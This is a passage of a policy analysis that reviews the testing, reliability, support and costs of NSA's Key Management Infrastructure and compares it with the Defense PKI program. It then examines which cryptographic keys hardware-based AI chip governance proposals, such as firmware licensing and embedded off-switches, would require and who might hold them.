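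The help desk was one reason KMI was found unsuitable. Its staff weren't ready to support a few test sites, and NSA was planning to deploy KMI to hundreds of accounts. NSA also lacked reliable configuration control, meaning control over which version of the software was running where.

### Tokens that failed

The Pentagon required tokens to run for an average of 10,000 hours between failures, and the 2011 tokens fell short. Before the 2012 test, the program office ran 120 tokens for a combined 86,000 hours under vibration and changing temperatures. DOT&E reported that this demonstrated the 10,000-hour average with 80 percent confidence.

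That comes to only about 717 hours per token, so the test couldn't show how tokens would behave after a year of use. In the 2012 operational test, 5 percent of tokens failed in about a month. If the 10,000-hour figure were right and people used their tokens eight hours a day for 25 working days, only about 2 percent should have failed. DOT&E asked for more tests of plugging tokens in and turning the power on and off, so it may have suspected these caused some of the failures.

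Each account's equipment came with ten tokens. If each token had an independent 5 percent chance of failing during the month, an account that used all ten had about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one failure. A failed token locks its owner out but shouldn't expose any keys, so the failures were mainly a reliability problem. Any security risk probably came from people who were locked out and borrowed a colleague's token.

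The program office began issuing new tokens in May 2014. The next year, during a test, the Army found 26 new tokens at its depot that failed the first time anyone tried to set them up. DOT&E reported this as a failure rate of 10.4 percent, which implies a batch of about 250. After the program office corrected the manufacturing problems that caused the failures, the depot's overall rate fell to 2.6 percent, or 52 of 1,978 tokens. If those 52 failures include the first 26, about 1.5 percent of the other tokens failed.

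In 2017, DOT&E was still asking for more reliable tokens and better quality control in the factory. In 2019, eight years after the first test, it didn't list tokens among KMI's remaining problems.

### The 2013 retest and the availability requirement

From January 14 to February 1, 2013, JITC tested KMI again at 13 service and agency sites and at the central infrastructure. A team had fixed the problems with moving accounts from EKMS, and NSA's configuration control had improved. DOT&E found KMI effective, suitable and secure, even though the redesigned tokens weren't ready for the test. In June the Pentagon approved full production of the client equipment.

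The retest also showed that the backup power supply at NSA's facility couldn't support both KMI's core nodes and their redundant systems, which contributed to outages during the test. Redundant systems don't help much if they depend on the same inadequate power supply as the core nodes. NSA finished expanding the supply in July 2013.

The Department of Defense set a minimum availability for KMI of 0.9980, which allows about 17.5 hours of downtime a year, and a goal of 0.9999, which allows about 53 minutes. Neither figure includes interruptions in external communications. If a base loses its network connection for a week, its managers can't reach KMI, but KMI's official availability doesn't change. The 2023 typhoon that cut off KMI at Camp Zama in Japan may have caused an interruption of this kind.

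The Department listed the availability minimum as met only in the 2012 test. For several other requirements, it listed both the 2012 test and the 2013 retest, so KMI may have missed the availability minimum in 2013. DOT&E didn't publish the measured figure for either test.

In any case, a 19-day retest is weak evidence about a whole year. The minimum allows only about 55 minutes of downtime in those 456 hours, so one two-hour power failure would put the system below it. Even a retest with no failures would be little evidence of how the system performs over the other 346 days.

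### Hundreds of accounts on an unsuitable system

NSA then added features in stages. In September 2014, JITC tested the first batch with 22 accounts and found no high-priority problems. DOT&E attributed much of the improvement to changes it had recommended, including automated software testing. But KMI staff had trouble uploading software packages for distribution, and the help desks still had too few trained people for a worldwide rollout.

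The 69 users in the 2015 test, who came from all four services and civil agencies, were satisfied with the new features and the system's stability. NSA also successfully switched to its backup site during live operations, which is good evidence that the central service could survive the loss of a site.

The problems were mainly with support. DOT&E wrote that new help desk technicians lacked experience with KMI and that NSA didn't have enough experienced staff to cover extended hours. It said it had reported the same problem in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but in its public article on the 2013 retest it had called help desk support adequate. The earlier criticism may be in the classified report.

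Another problem was a security measure that required periodic re-verification of account holders, key processors, tokens and client computers. If someone missed a re-verification, service stopped without warning. NSA had designed KMI so that an account could operate on its own for six to nine months, but the re-verifications and enforced software updates made that impossible. DOT&E identified submarines, remote deployments, the National Guard and the Army Reserve as needing this independence.

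The verdict, published in DOT&E's fiscal 2016 article, was that KMI was effective, with some problems, but not suitable. The Pentagon allowed a limited rollout in December 2015 and told NSA and the services to reduce the suitability problems. By October 2016, 549 accounts had moved to KMI: 235 in the Navy, 192 in the Air Force, 97 in the Army and 25 in defense agencies. JITC held no operational tests that fiscal year because the next software wasn't ready. So the services were depending on a system that had failed its latest suitability test, though most of the failings were in the support around it and users were fairly happy.

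### Good enough for today, but not for ten years

The June–July 2017 test separated daily use from long-term upkeep. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2* article for fiscal 2017 judged KMI suitable for day-to-day operations but not for long-term sustainment. Testers found seven "Priority 2" defects, presumably the second most serious grade, but the reasons for the verdict lay elsewhere:

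- The services hadn't fully set up and stocked their regional warehouses for spare parts.
- NSA didn't have enough staff, especially at the alternate site.
- The separate system for training users was down for anywhere from hours to days in each two-week class.
- NSA lacked accurate procedures for installing certain keys that asymmetric key orders depend on.

Managers could still order keys now despite these problems, but the problems would matter more after a few years, when equipment had worn out and trained people had moved to other jobs.

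The program office had scheduled four operational tests in 13 months to meet its deployment date, though even two in a year is normally a major effort. DOT&E said this schedule was exhausting the users and the test team. In an assessment early that year, JITC had tested some new features using simulators that the developer supplied and that JITC hadn't independently validated.

In late 2017, JITC found 15 high-priority defects in the last batch of features for this increment, and the features didn't perform successfully in the full test in April–June 2018. One serious problem stopped the planned transfer of NATO accounts to KMI. DOT&E postponed its verdicts until the program office had fixed the problems and JITC had retested the system.

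In March 2018, the Pentagon delegated the deployment decision to NSA's acquisition executive. DOT&E still evaluated the tests independently, but NSA, which ran KMI, now decided whether the results were good enough.

KMI passed operational testing in May–June 2019. DOT&E found the software effective, suitable and secure for continued use, and NSA authorized full deployment that November. KMI still had trouble synchronizing account data when some Navy accounts and all NATO accounts transferred keys to accounts outside the system. Security alerts were also slow to download.

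The pass is less convincing because NSA had temporarily added staff for the test, as it had the year before, so the testers saw better support than users would normally get. DOT&E reported the extra staff and warned that recurring shortages affected long-term upkeep.

### The help desk and configuration control after approval

JITC ran no operational tests in fiscal 2020, and DOT&E said the deployed software had remained stable. DOT&E largely repeated its 2019 criticisms, which suggests that NSA hadn't fixed the old failures but isn't independent evidence of new ones.

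The NSA help desk for defense agencies and users outside the Department of Defense had high turnover, and its staff didn't know the system well enough. The military services run their own help desks for their members, which DOT&E had found adequate in 2019. An Army manager with a problem might therefore have gotten better help than a manager at a civilian agency.

The other problem was configuration control, which DOT&E had first reported in 2012. KMI's central sites need to run matching software with matching data. If they don't, a switch to the backup site might leave a manager unable to find an order that the main site had accepted. DOT&E said keeping the sites consistent would take experienced administrators, strict procedures and enough staff, and NSA was short of staff.

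### A test environment unlike the live one

NSA tests new software on a separate copy of KMI before installing it on the live system. If the two systems differ, software can work in testing and then fail in live use. As early as 2017, poor maintenance of the copy interrupted tests, and some users lost access because nobody had re-verified their roles.

Five years later, the copy still didn't match, and DOT&E warned in its fiscal 2022 article that the mismatch might prevent NSA from finding problems before it deployed a new version. The program office said it would update both systems together as part of CI-3. A year later it had started that work but not finished it, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) repeated the recommendation.

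DOT&E was also worried that the fiscal 2022 schedule for CI-3 had people planning, running and reporting on tests at the same time. Testers who have to plan the next test before they've finished reporting on the last one may learn about a fault too late to check for it in the next test.

By fiscal 2023, four efforts overlapped: CI-3, maintenance of the old EKMS, work to synchronize the catalogs of symmetric keys, and new software for exchanging data between systems. DOT&E said that running this many in parallel added risk. The program had also departed from its approved test strategy, partly because NSA had to replace aging hardware before it could deliver new software. JITC planned to test as many as six releases together, which saves time but probably makes it harder to trace a fault to the release that caused it.

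### What the public can learn about security

DOT&E's public verdicts on security are very short. In 2012, it was waiting for a "red team," a group that plays the attacker. In 2013, it wrote "KMI is secure" and put the details in a classified annex. JITC didn't evaluate security in its 2014 test. The 2015 results were also classified, and DOT&E later said that JITC couldn't fully assess security until it had done an adversarial assessment of the next version. DOT&E didn't publicly report when that assessment took place, but its 2019 verdict of "secure" suggests it had been done by then.

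Outsiders can't tell how hard the attackers in the tests tried, what they reached or what NSA repaired afterwards. They also can't tell whether the tests included a dishonest account manager, the modern equivalent of John Walker. The long public list of crashes, failed tokens and untrained help desk staff is evidence about reliability and upkeep, but it is very little evidence about whether someone could steal keys from KMI.

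Bad test results are sometimes made public despite classification. NSA also develops much of the Defense Department's Public Key Infrastructure, which issues the certificates that people and computers use to identify themselves. DOT&E said publicly that the part serving devices, such as web servers, couldn't survive attacks by a moderately capable opponent. It also said that the program office had dealt with all but one of the problems and planned no further operational security test of that part before the decision on full deployment. NSA declared full deployment in April 2025.

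DOT&E has published no comparable failure for KMI, which is mildly reassuring, but the two positive verdicts, in 2013 and 2019, covered older versions of the software.

### The latest results

JITC tested the first part of CI-3, called Release 0, between October 2024 and January 2025. DOT&E summarized the results in its annual report for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026. Users could order, generate and transfer keys. Over-the-network keying worked until an upgrade broke the connections.

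An upgrade also broke working functions in the 2011 test, but the whole system was unstable at the time. This time only one function failed, though the services are counting on it to replace hand-carried keys. DOT&E didn't say publicly which connections failed or for how long, so the Army's favorable reports about iApp, its tool for sending keys over networks, could be accurate even though this test went badly.

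DOT&E found Release 0 unsuitable. JITC and the services reported many problems with support, training and upkeep, and users complained in particular about how NSA tracked and processed trouble tickets, the records of their requests for help. JITC hadn't yet carried out a cyber assessment. DOT&E no longer recommended making the test environment match the live one, perhaps because the hardware update had solved the problem.

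DOT&E observed this test, but it had fewer staff later in 2025, after a restructuring. When JITC tested a military medical records system that summer, DOT&E was too short-staffed to approve the final test plan or observe the test. If the same thing happened with KMI, the public would lose much of its independent information about the system.

Users tried Releases 1 through 7 in July and August 2025, and JITC followed with a reduced-scope assessment in November. DOT&E gave no results for either in the March 2026 report. JITC planned a fuller test of the seven releases for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. DOT&E also promised to report its findings on CI-3's resistance to cyberattack that year.

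## What the systems cost

NSA had been developing KMI for more than 17 years when JITC began testing the first part of CI-3 in October 2024. The Pentagon has published a detailed cost estimate for the previous increment, CI-2, but it doesn't cover EKMS, CI-3 or most of what the services spend running their accounts.

### The estimate for CI-2

According to the Department of Defense's *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report Key Management Infrastructure Increment 2*, CI-2 would cost $539.3 million to acquire. Operation and support would bring its lifetime cost to $702.7 million.

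These figures are in "then-year" dollars, with each year's spending in that year's prices. The Department also gives them in "base-year" dollars, which remove inflation by restating all spending in the prices of one year, here 2005. At 2 percent inflation, work that cost $100 million in 2005 would cost about $122 million in 2015, but its base-year cost would still be $100 million. The Department measures overruns in base-year dollars, so inflation alone doesn't count as an overrun.

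| $ million | Original, then-year | 2016, then-year | Original, 2005 dollars | 2016, 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 529.3 | 539.3 | 459.2 | 467.1 |
| Operation and support | 149.9 | 163.4 | 115.6 | 118.7 |
| Life cycle | 679.2 | 702.7 | 574.8 | 585.8 |

In 2005 dollars, the 2016 estimate is 1.9 percent above the original, a surprisingly small overrun for a system whose early software crashed every few hours. But the "original" estimate probably isn't the first. It dates from October 2012, five and a half years after development began and nine months after the Pentagon decided that the program was in serious trouble.

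In January 2012, the responsible official determined that KMI had undergone a "critical change," a legal category for large delays or cost increases in major government computer programs. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the program 12 more months and another $49 million for development. The Department of Defense attributes the critical change to new performance requirements. The restructuring also included orders to involve users more systematically and make better use of metrics to track progress, so the program had probably been weak in both areas.

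The October 2012 estimate probably already includes the $49 million. If so, the acquisition estimate before the restructuring was about $480 million in then-year dollars, and the 2016 figure is about 12 percent higher. The $480 million may itself differ from what NSA expected when development began in 2007.

The support estimate grew by 9 percent in then-year dollars but by less than 3 percent in 2005 dollars, so most of the increase comes from higher prices, presumably because NSA expected to do the work later. The original estimate for support was 1.30 times as high in then-year dollars as in 2005 dollars, and by 2016 the ratio was 1.38. At 2 percent inflation, prices take about 13 years to rise by the first ratio and 16 years by the second, so the average date of support spending moved from roughly 2018 to roughly 2021. In 2016 the program office reported a delay of only ten months, so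 it may also have extended the support period or changed its inflation forecast.

CI-2 probably cost more to acquire than the estimated $539.3 million. In 2016 the program office expected a full deployment decision in February 2018, but NSA made it 21 months later, in November 2019. The estimate averages about $4.1 million a month from April 2007 to February 2018. Another 21 months at that rate would add about $87 million, though spending often falls toward the end of development.

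The government bore most of the financial risk of developing KMI. The Pentagon chose cost-type contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. It rejected fixed-price contracts, which would have made the contractor pay for overruns, because the work was so complex that it was "impossible to precisely estimate the cost."

### Two decades of schedule

In December 2004 the Pentagon ordered a study of four options: leave EKMS as it was, modify it, build KMI in increments, or attempt a more radical "transformational" system. The analysts recommended building KMI in increments.

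| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The Pentagon approves development of CI-2 |
| October 2011 | The Pentagon approves initial production of Spiral 1 |
| January 2012 | The critical change leads to a new target of April 2017 for the full deployment decision |
| June 2013 | The Pentagon approves full production of client equipment |
| December 2015 | The Pentagon allows a limited rollout of the first Spiral 2 software |
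| 2016 | The program office moves the expected decision to February 2018 |
| November 2019 | NSA authorizes full deployment of CI-2 |
| 2021 | The program office begins developing CI-3 |
| September 2023 | NSA resets the CI-3 baseline |
| March 2026 | DOT&E reports that the CI-3 decision will come in fiscal 2027 "or later" |

The April 2017 target included the 12 extra months, so the target before the restructuring was presumably April 2016. NSA authorized full deployment 31 months after the revised target, or about 43 months after the earlier one.

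In 2016, the program office reported a ten-month delay, a "significant change" that required NSA to notify Congress. A delay of more than a year could have counted as another critical change and led to a new review of the program's costs. In its annual report, the Department of Defense doesn't give a reason for the delay.

DOT&E gave July 2021 as the start of CI-3 in its fiscal 2023 article, but January 2021 in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The two dates may refer to different stages of the work, or one may be an error.

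The fiscal 2027 target for the CI-3 deployment decision has also become less definite. In March 2026, DOT&E gave the date as fiscal 2027 "or later" and reported that the program office still hadn't updated its acquisition strategy, which it had planned to do by early fiscal 2024. Even a decision in fiscal 2027 would come about 20 years after the Pentagon approved development of CI-2.

The cost of CI-3 has probably grown too, because NSA expanded the contract in 2023.

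### The Public Key Infrastructure program

At the same time, NSA was developing Increment 2 of the Public Key Infrastructure (PKI), the Defense Department's certificate system. The same NSA official certified the business case for both programs, and the Pentagon reported their costs in the same format.

PKI's requirements were at least as demanding in some respects. The system had to be available 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for KMI. It had to issue a certificate within 30 seconds and publish a new revocation list within six hours of a report that a private key had been compromised.

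According to the Department of Defense's *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report Public Key Infrastructure Increment 2* (2016), PKI would cost less than half as much as KMI to acquire but far more to support:

| $ million | KMI CI-2 | PKI Increment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, then-year | 539.3 | 243.5 |
| Operation and support, then-year | 163.4 | 287.8 |
| Life cycle, then-year | 702.7 | 531.3 |
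| Life cycle, base-year | 585.8 (2005 dollars) | 499.5 (2015 dollars) |
| Life cycle, 2024 dollars | About 940 | About 660 |

The last row converts the figures to 2024 dollars using the U.S. Consumer Price Index for urban consumers, which averaged 195.3 in 2005, 237.0 in 2015 and 313.7 in 2024. This multiplies the KMI figure by 1.61 and the PKI figure by 1.32. The index tracks household prices, and the wages of programmers with security clearances may have risen at a different rate. Consumer prices have risen since 2024, so KMI's estimate would be closer to $1 billion in 2026 dollars.

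Support makes up 54 percent of PKI's then-year total but only 23 percent of KMI's. PKI's estimate should include ten years of support, and the Department capped the average cost of that support at $29.6 million a year in 2015 dollars for 2019 to 2028. The Department doesn't state how many years of support KMI's estimate covers. If it was also ten, support would cost about $14 million a year in 2015 dollars, about half of PKI's cap.

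That seems low for a system with accounts around the world. The services run their own help desks, which probably explains part of why the figure is so low. A tight support budget may be one reason NSA's help desk was short of trained staff for so long, although cleared specialists can be hard to hire even with enough money.

A life-cycle estimate can leave out large costs. PKI's first estimate didn't include the full ten years of support. When NSA's cost estimators prepared a new one after a critical change in 2013, the increase was large enough to count as a critical change by itself.

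PKI's acquisition estimate then rose by 24 percent in 2015 dollars, from $195.9 million to $242.2 million, while its support estimate fell by 16 percent. The life-cycle total barely changed. The Department counts all work in the operating phase as support, whatever fund pays for it, and PKI expected to enter that phase seven months late. The delay may have moved some work from the support estimate to the acquisition estimate.

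#### Why PKI was late

The Pentagon commissioned a study of the 2013 critical change from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization. *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2 Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Gould, Aronin and Bronson, 2015) found mainly that nobody had understood how much work it would take to track and manage the tokens that users needed to log in to the military's Secret network. The analysts blamed NSA's program managers, the services and the senior group that oversaw the work, saying they should have understood the requirement from the start and then failed to fix the problems promptly.

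The official explanation was that PKI had failed its operational tests, leaving too little time to correct the faults before a March 2014 deadline. Gould and colleagues attributed those failures to the misunderstanding about tokens. They also criticized the acquisition rules, which gave a program five years to finish while letting users decide what it should contain. They argued that this could work only if someone kept a schedule showing the people and money each item needed, and they found no well-documented one in the program documents they examined.

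KMI had similar trouble with tokens and support, and NSA ran both programs. This is some evidence that NSA and the services estimated the cost of software better than the cost of getting equipment to users and keeping it working, though it doesn't prove that KMI's delays had the same cause.

Gould and colleagues also found that the program had deferred substantial work to later increments. Finishing that work would take more money, which Congress probably wouldn't see as an overrun on Increment 2. An increment can therefore stay close to its budget partly because it delivers less. KMI's estimate is similarly incomplete because it excludes the cost of replacing EKMS's central key delivery, which NSA left to CI-3.

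PKI eventually took longer than KMI. NSA approved full deployment in December 2024, almost 11 years after the March 2014 deadline.

### What the services pay

The KMI estimate includes no procurement money, while PKI's includes $62.9 million. Yet every KMI account needs client equipment. Development money may have paid for some early units, but the services probably bought most of the rest from their own budgets.

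They also had to pay for the move from EKMS. A U.S. Army budget paper from 2017 shows that the Army started replacing the software at its accounts in fiscal 2012 and had to finish by December 2017, when the account level of EKMS was due to shut down. The deadline came almost two years before NSA authorized full deployment of CI-2. The Army had to support accounts on both systems for at least five years. Its key management program also covered the Simple Key Loader and software for planning radio networks.

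The U.S. Air Force's budget papers give some figures for research and development. In a paper from about 2006, planners expected to spend less than $5 million a year on KMI through fiscal 2011. The next table compares forecasts from that paper and from the Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) with later figures from the 2011 exhibit and the 2015 and 2017 exhibits of the same title.

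| Fiscal year | Forecast for KMI, $ million | Later figure, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| 2011 | 4.3 | 15.4 |
| 2014 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 2015 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 2016 | 7.1 | 14.6 |

The later figures for these five years total about twice the forecasts. The budget lines don't show how much of the increase came from higher costs and how much from work the Air Force chose to add.

The Air Force's work on KMI comes to about $94 million for fiscal 2010 to 2018, based on adding the most recent figure for each year. This total mixes money for past years with requests and forecasts, so it's only a rough guide to actual spending. Adding it to the $539.3 million could count some money twice, because the Department of Defense doesn't break that figure down by agency and may have included some money from the military services.

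The Air Force papers also show about $29 million for continued research and development on EKMS between fiscal 2005 and 2017, a total that again includes some forecasts. Around 2006, planners expected this spending to fall below $1 million by fiscal 2010, but the later figure for that year was $3.5 million. The Air Force planned to spend nothing on EKMS development from fiscal 2018 onward, although NSA's central EKMS facility continued to supply keys.

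The equipment that uses the keys costs much more to develop than the system that manages them. For fiscal 2010, the U.S. Air Force listed $131.9 million for modernizing its cryptographic equipment, about 11 times as much as for KMI. The full cost of protecting military communications includes that money, but most of it would be necessary under any key management system.

### The Leidos contract

Much of the work on KMI has gone to Leidos. The company won the Spiral 2 development contract in July 2012, when it was called Science Applications International Corporation, and changed its name the following year. It is also the prime contractor for CI-3.

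In January 2025, Leidos announced a separate contract with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy engineering organization. According to ASDNews' *Leidos Wins $120M Cybersecurity and Cryptographic Key Management Contract* (2025), a reprint of the company's announcement, Leidos would design, test and maintain technology for key management systems for customers including the Department of Defense, intelligence agencies and civilian agencies. The contract covered one year, with four one-year options, and would be worth $120 million if the Navy used all four.

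That would average $24 million a year, but the Navy initially committed much less. In *Leidos wins $120M US Navy NIWC PACIFIC Key Management Architecture & Engineering*, the trade site OrangeSlices AI lists what appears to be the same award, with an initial obligation of $2.1 million and a start date of September 13, 2024, four months before the announcement.

The listing shows one bidder. Probably few companies have both cleared staff and experience with these systems, so the Navy may have had little bargaining power on price. The contract covers cybersecurity engineering as well as key management, and some of the work may support systems other than KMI. The $120 million is therefore a poor measure of what KMI costs to run, and adding it to the CI-2 estimate would be wrong.

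### Cost per account

Calculating the cost per account requires knowing how many accounts CI-2 eventually served. The best figure in the official documents discussed here is 549, the number of accounts that had moved to KMI by October 2016, when the rollout was still limited. The Department of Defense's figure of 400 counts the units it allowed NSA to buy during initial production, and an account may have more than one unit.

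Dividing the life-cycle estimate of $702.7 million by 549 gives $1.28 million per account in then-year dollars, or about $1.7 million in 2024 dollars. If more accounts joined later, as NSA planned, the true cost per account under the same estimate would be lower. The next table shows how this cost changes with the number of accounts, and the two larger counts are only examples.

| Accounts | Then-year dollars per account | 2024 dollars per account |
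|---|---|---|
| 549 | $1,280,000 | $1,710,000 |
| 1,000 | $703,000 | $941,000 |
| 3,000 | $234,000 | $314,000 |

These figures don't include the people who run the accounts. If each account takes the equivalent of one full-time person, at $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, staffing 549 accounts would cost about $55 million a year. In ten years, that would exceed the entire acquisition estimate for CI-2. Staffing 3,000 accounts would cost $300 million a year and exceed the estimate in less than two years.

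The real staffing cost could be several times higher or lower, since some accounts supply a large base and others a single ship. But the people who handle the keys may well cost more than the system that makes and delivers them. In that case, automation could save a lot of money, even at KMI's prices, if it reduced the time people spend carrying, counting and signing for keys.

The cost per account is also a poor guide to the price of a smaller system, such as one that held only chip governance keys. NSA had to pay for most of KMI's software and its central sites before the first account could use them. A system with the same functions and a tenth of the accounts would therefore cost much more than a tenth as much, but one that needed only a few of those functions could be far cheaper.

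## Which keys AI chip governance would need and who might hold them

How much of KMI a chip governance system would need depends on which keys it has. The main proposals involve four kinds of keys, which give their holders very different amounts of power.

### The keys and what they do

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls how it runs. The manufacturer signs each version with a firmware signing key, and the chip won't start a version unless the signature matches a public key stored in the chip. A license signing key would work similarly, but its holder would use it to approve the chip's continued operation instead of its software.

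Each chip can also have its own identity key. The private half stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign statements about itself, such as which firmware version it is running. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so anyone who receives a statement can check which chip it came from.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to revoke or replace the other keys. That authority may require a separate key, but it can also come with the firmware key, because a firmware update can contain a new public key for checking licenses.

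The last two columns of this table are mostly inferences from what each key does.

| Key | How many | What a thief could do | If every copy is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | One or a few per manufacturer | Install firmware that ignores licenses | Nobody can update the firmware |
| License signing key | One, or one per batch of chips | License any chip that trusts the key | Chips stop when their licenses run out |
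| Chip identity key | One per chip | Impersonate that chip | The chip can't prove which chip it is |
| Revocation and replacement key | One or a few | Make chips trust the thief's keys or reject genuine ones | Nobody can replace a stolen key |

Losing a license key could be as serious as having it stolen. When a ship loses its radio key, the fleet can load another, but a chip that trusts only one license key cannot accept a replacement.

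### License checks in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version of "offline licensing," an idea from two earlier reports. A regulator licenses each chip for a set amount of work, and the chip halts after completing it.

The license is a small file containing the chip's identification number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in about a week. The check works like this:

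1. The chip starts and verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's memory.
3. It checks that the license is for this chip, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before.
4. It verifies the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware.
5. If any check fails, the chip does no computing and displays a request for a new license.
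6. If the license passes, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
7. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The chip doesn't need a network connection, because its owner can email the identification number to the regulator and load the license by hand. If the owner turns the chip off, they lose the unused allowance.

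Step 6 needs memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses on the chip, but there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If each license uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could receive a new license about every 18 days over a five-year life. The regulator might then have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to stop. Petrie also describes an alternative in which the chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs that number.

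An owner might also save up licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licenses only after receiving a statement, signed with the chip's identity key, showing that the chip has used its old ones.

The weak point is step 4. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so only the manufacturer's signature protects it. Whoever holds the firmware key can sign firmware that contains a different public key or doesn't check licenses. The regulator's control therefore depends on the manufacturer's firmware key, however well the regulator guards its own key.

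Petrie warns that somebody could steal the firmware key or get an employee to introduce a backdoor. A chipmaker could also remove a restriction by mistake. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model.

Chips can block old firmware with a "ratchet," a counter that only goes up and sets the lowest version the chip will accept. But any owner who hasn't moved the ratchet past a faulty version can keep using that version indefinitely.

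Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. These are rough guesses, because chipmakers don't publish the details of their security hardware.

### Off-switches built into the circuits

A determined attacker with physical access to a chip might defeat a single check in firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of separate checks instead. Each is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a simple but essential operation such as routing data. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control.

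1. When the chip is turned on, each block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number and sends it back.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its wiring.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which decreases with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

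The random number makes each license useless for any other request. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022.

A firmware update can't change a public key that is part of the wiring, so this design removes the manufacturer's easiest way around the regulator. But it also means nobody can replace the key after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten keys for a million chips, one stolen key would expose 100,000 of them. Keeping all ten keys in the same safe would remove most of the benefit, because this helps only if a thief who reaches one key can't reach the others.

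Petrie chose a design in which chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location. Revoking a stolen license key is hard for the same reason. A smuggler with the key could keep licensing his own hidden chips because they would never receive the revocation.

This design also needs very many signatures. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Even the firmware design, with one license a week for each of a million chips, needs more than one signature per second. People can't review each of these, so computers would have to sign under rules that the key's holders set.

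Petrie would also give some blocks a secret key instead of a public one, in case quantum computers break today's signature methods. The authorizer would then have to keep matching secret keys for every chip, and someone would have to load the keys at a trusted facility. This would bring back much of the work of managing COMSEC keys.

### What flexible guarantees add

A license can only permit or stop a chip's use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could also prove what a chip has done or enforce rules about its use. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out.

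The guarantee processor would sign statements with its identity key. A government could use such a statement, for example, to show a rival that the computing used to train a model was below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the private key. The circuit would have no connection to the processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

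Owners could use the processor only to prove claims, or its firmware could also enforce rules, such as blocking large training runs that skip a safety test or letting a model run only on approved chips. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A key that approves rules is more powerful than one that approves licenses, because its holder could decide what the chips may be used for as well as whether they run.

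The proposal could also require chips to stop working unless their firmware is updated at regular intervals, such as every three months. The firmware key would then work as a license key too, because its holder could stop every chip by withholding updates. The deadline would also limit the damage from a stolen license key. The smuggler's hidden chips would need genuine new firmware within three months, and that firmware could contain a new public key for licenses. This works only if the smuggler hasn't also stolen the firmware key.

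Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but say several technical problems remain and early versions may have to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, which is much harder than stopping ordinary smugglers.

### What existed in late 2026

Some of these keys are already in use. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes firmware authentication, protection against old firmware, and key revocation. The chip can also prove its identity cryptographically. There is no public sign that any major chipmaker had deployed licenses signed by a regulator by late 2026.

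Congress was close to requiring something more limited. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to the smuggling of AI chips to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported in 2026 that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it. In November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's annual defense bill included the Act, but that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it.

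*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put the Act in the final defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, so the Act wasn't yet law.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None of these reports describes a requirement for licenses or remote disabling. But the version that passed the House committee told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, which could eventually lead to either.

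The Act doesn't specify how to track a chip. Transformer describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and the chip signs its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Of the four kinds of key, this method needs mainly the chip's identity key. A smuggler who extracted that key could use it to sign replies from a computer near the server and take the chip anywhere.

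An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But shortly before the December agreement, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

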